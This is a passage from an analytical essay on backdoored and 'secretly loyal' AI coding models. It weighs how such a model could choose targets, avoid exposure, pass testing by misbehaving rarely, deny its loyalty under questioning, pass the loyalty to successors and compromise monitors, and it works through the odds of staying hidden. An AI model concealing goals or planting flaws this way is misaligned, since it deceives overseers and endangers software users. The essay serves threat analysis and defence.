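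The August report expressed confidence that countermeasures to the code-backdoor path should be possible and that Anthropic would pay for them "if required". thezvi wanted a firmer commitment that specified in advance what would count as "required" and what the company would then do.

### The secret-loyalty argument

In 2026, Tom Davidson and other researchers described how a human attacker might also try to use a model's own judgement. In most experiments with compromised models, the attacker decides in advance what triggers the hidden behaviour and what the model then does. With a secret loyalty, the attacker chooses only whose interests the model should serve. During each task, the model works out whether it can help that person, company or state, how likely someone is to notice, and what to do.

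A model that was good at recognising which programs are worth attacking would largely escape the trade-off between breadth and secrecy. Suppose a fixed trigger puts backdoors in 100 programs, of which only five are worth attacking. If each backdoor has an independent 5% chance of exposure per year, there is about a 0.6% chance that all 100 stay hidden for a year. If the model put backdoors only in the five valuable programs, the chance that all of them stay hidden would be about 77%. The model could also vary the flaw from one program to the next.

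Scanners that look for a trigger phrase would have little to find, but Davidson and others see some ways for defenders to detect a loyal model. Only a limited number of people and organisations are likely to want such a model and be able to create one, so testers can check the most plausible candidates. A model that keeps considering whether to act may also show signs of this in its internal activity, even in tasks where it decides not to act.

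In the most serious scenario, a loyal model helps train its successors and passes its loyalty on to them, so the attack would outlast any single model. Someone who controlled the training could also compromise the AI systems meant to monitor it.

### Objections to it

The main objection is that a loyalty is much harder to train into a model than a fixed response, as Lamerton and Roger found. Anthropic reported similar trouble when it deliberately trained misaligned models for study. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce consistent or subtle misbehaviour, and models trained to lie usually admitted it when pressed. In one project, researchers used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden goal, and then needed intensive further training to stop it from confessing.

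Some people think this overstates the difficulty. A capable model can already describe what the Chinese government wants, for example, and how a secret agent behaves, so training might only need to connect the two. But playing a part when asked is easier than pursuing a goal unprompted, in unfamiliar projects, over thousands of tasks. The evidence so far favours the view that such training is difficult, but it comes from small or older models and conflicts on one important point. Lamerton and Roger's models never admitted their loyalty under direct questioning, even when the auditor knew roughly what to ask about.

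A selective attack would also lose its advantage in secrecy if the model chose targets poorly. Suppose a coding model performed about as well as Lamerton and Roger's models, acting in 70% of the right cases and 1% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 programs, of which five were worth attacking, it would plant about 100 unwanted backdoors and three or four useful ones. The chance of keeping them all secret for a year would fall back to about 0.5%. The model may make fewer mistakes with code than with conversations chosen to be confusing, but when most programs aren't worth attacking, a selective attack needs an extremely low error rate.

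Wide use makes such errors riskier for the attacker, because every customer keeps the code and many keep records of the session. A very capable model could reduce this risk by misbehaving only once in a great many tasks. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to pass testing but still do so in a larger deployment. Anthropic told METR that the model scored poorly, but the company had little confidence in the result because it thought the test had not brought out the model's full ability.

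The last objection is that training a loyal model would take longer than stealing a password or tampering with a package, would require access that fewer attackers have, and might fail without the attacker knowing why. It makes more sense for a state that wants access to many future targets it can't yet identify, or for someone who already controls a model's training and would need little extra effort.

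### Which disagreements rest on evidence

Researchers could use today's models to establish the facts in some of these disputes. They could train a larger model to favour one organisation when it writes code, count the examples needed, and measure how often it does so in the wrong project. They could also test how much a model's behaviour changes when it classifies a scenario as artificial, as METR recommended. Reported attacks already provide good support for the claim that hijacking a tool takes fewer resources.

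Other disputes depend on forecasts. Nobody can test whether a future model will recognise valuable targets, hide a flaw from reviewers who use equally capable models, or wait months for a good opportunity. People who expect these abilities soon have reason to worry about secret loyalties, even though present attempts are unreliable. Those who accept the same experimental results but expect monitoring to improve at the same rate can worry less.

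Anthropic wrote in February that serious sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, depending on the models' goals and how closely the company monitored them. Claude now writes most of the company's code, so the amount of work models do is moving towards that scenario, and more of the reassurance has to come from monitoring and evidence about the models' goals.

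The same question arises for institutions that use models without training them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can pose the same practical risk as a disloyal employee, but that agencies' rules on insiders don't yet cover such models. It recommends adapting measures such as continuous evaluation to models. These measures would be useful whichever forecasts are right, because they would give the agency some protection against a model secretly loyal to someone else, a poisoned model and a model with goals of its own.

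### Narrow attacks and simultaneous ones

A narrow attack needs only one usable backdoor in one product or organisation. Groups that hijack tools have already done this. An insider at a leading laboratory could plausibly do it too, as could somebody able to persuade a particular company to adopt an altered open-weight model. An outsider who poisons public data might eventually get a flaw into some program, but would have little control over which one. A misaligned model could write a single backdoor, since it already writes the code, but it is unclear whether any current model has a lasting goal that would lead it to do so.

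Attacking consumer devices, business systems and critical infrastructure at the same time is far more demanding, partly because these systems change at different speeds. Suppose new code takes two years to reach plant controllers. The attacker has to keep the whole operation secret until then. If 18 programs are affected and each has a 5% chance of exposure per year, the chance that none is exposed falls from about 40% after one year to 16% after two. If business developers rewrite half of the affected code each year, only a quarter of the backdoors in business systems will remain after two years.

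An attacker using separate backdoors would also need all of them to work. If each of the three settings independently had a 20% chance of containing a usable backdoor when the attacker needed it, the chance that all three did would be 0.8%. A single backdoored component shared by all three settings could raise that chance to nearly 20%, but one discovery would then expose the whole attack.

A state with lasting access either to a component that all three settings share or to the training of a leading model is therefore the most plausible source of such an attack. The shared component is the more credible route, because the attack on XZ Utils came close to putting a backdoor in most Linux servers without compromising any model. Even a state would find it much easier to get backdoors into all three settings than to use them together, because each kind of plant or network needs its own preparation.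 Criminals could reach many systems through the same component but would have little reason to wait. Outsiders who poison data and publishers of altered models lack the control that such an attack requires. A misaligned model would have to coordinate across many sessions and several generations of models, which no experiment has come close to demonstrating.
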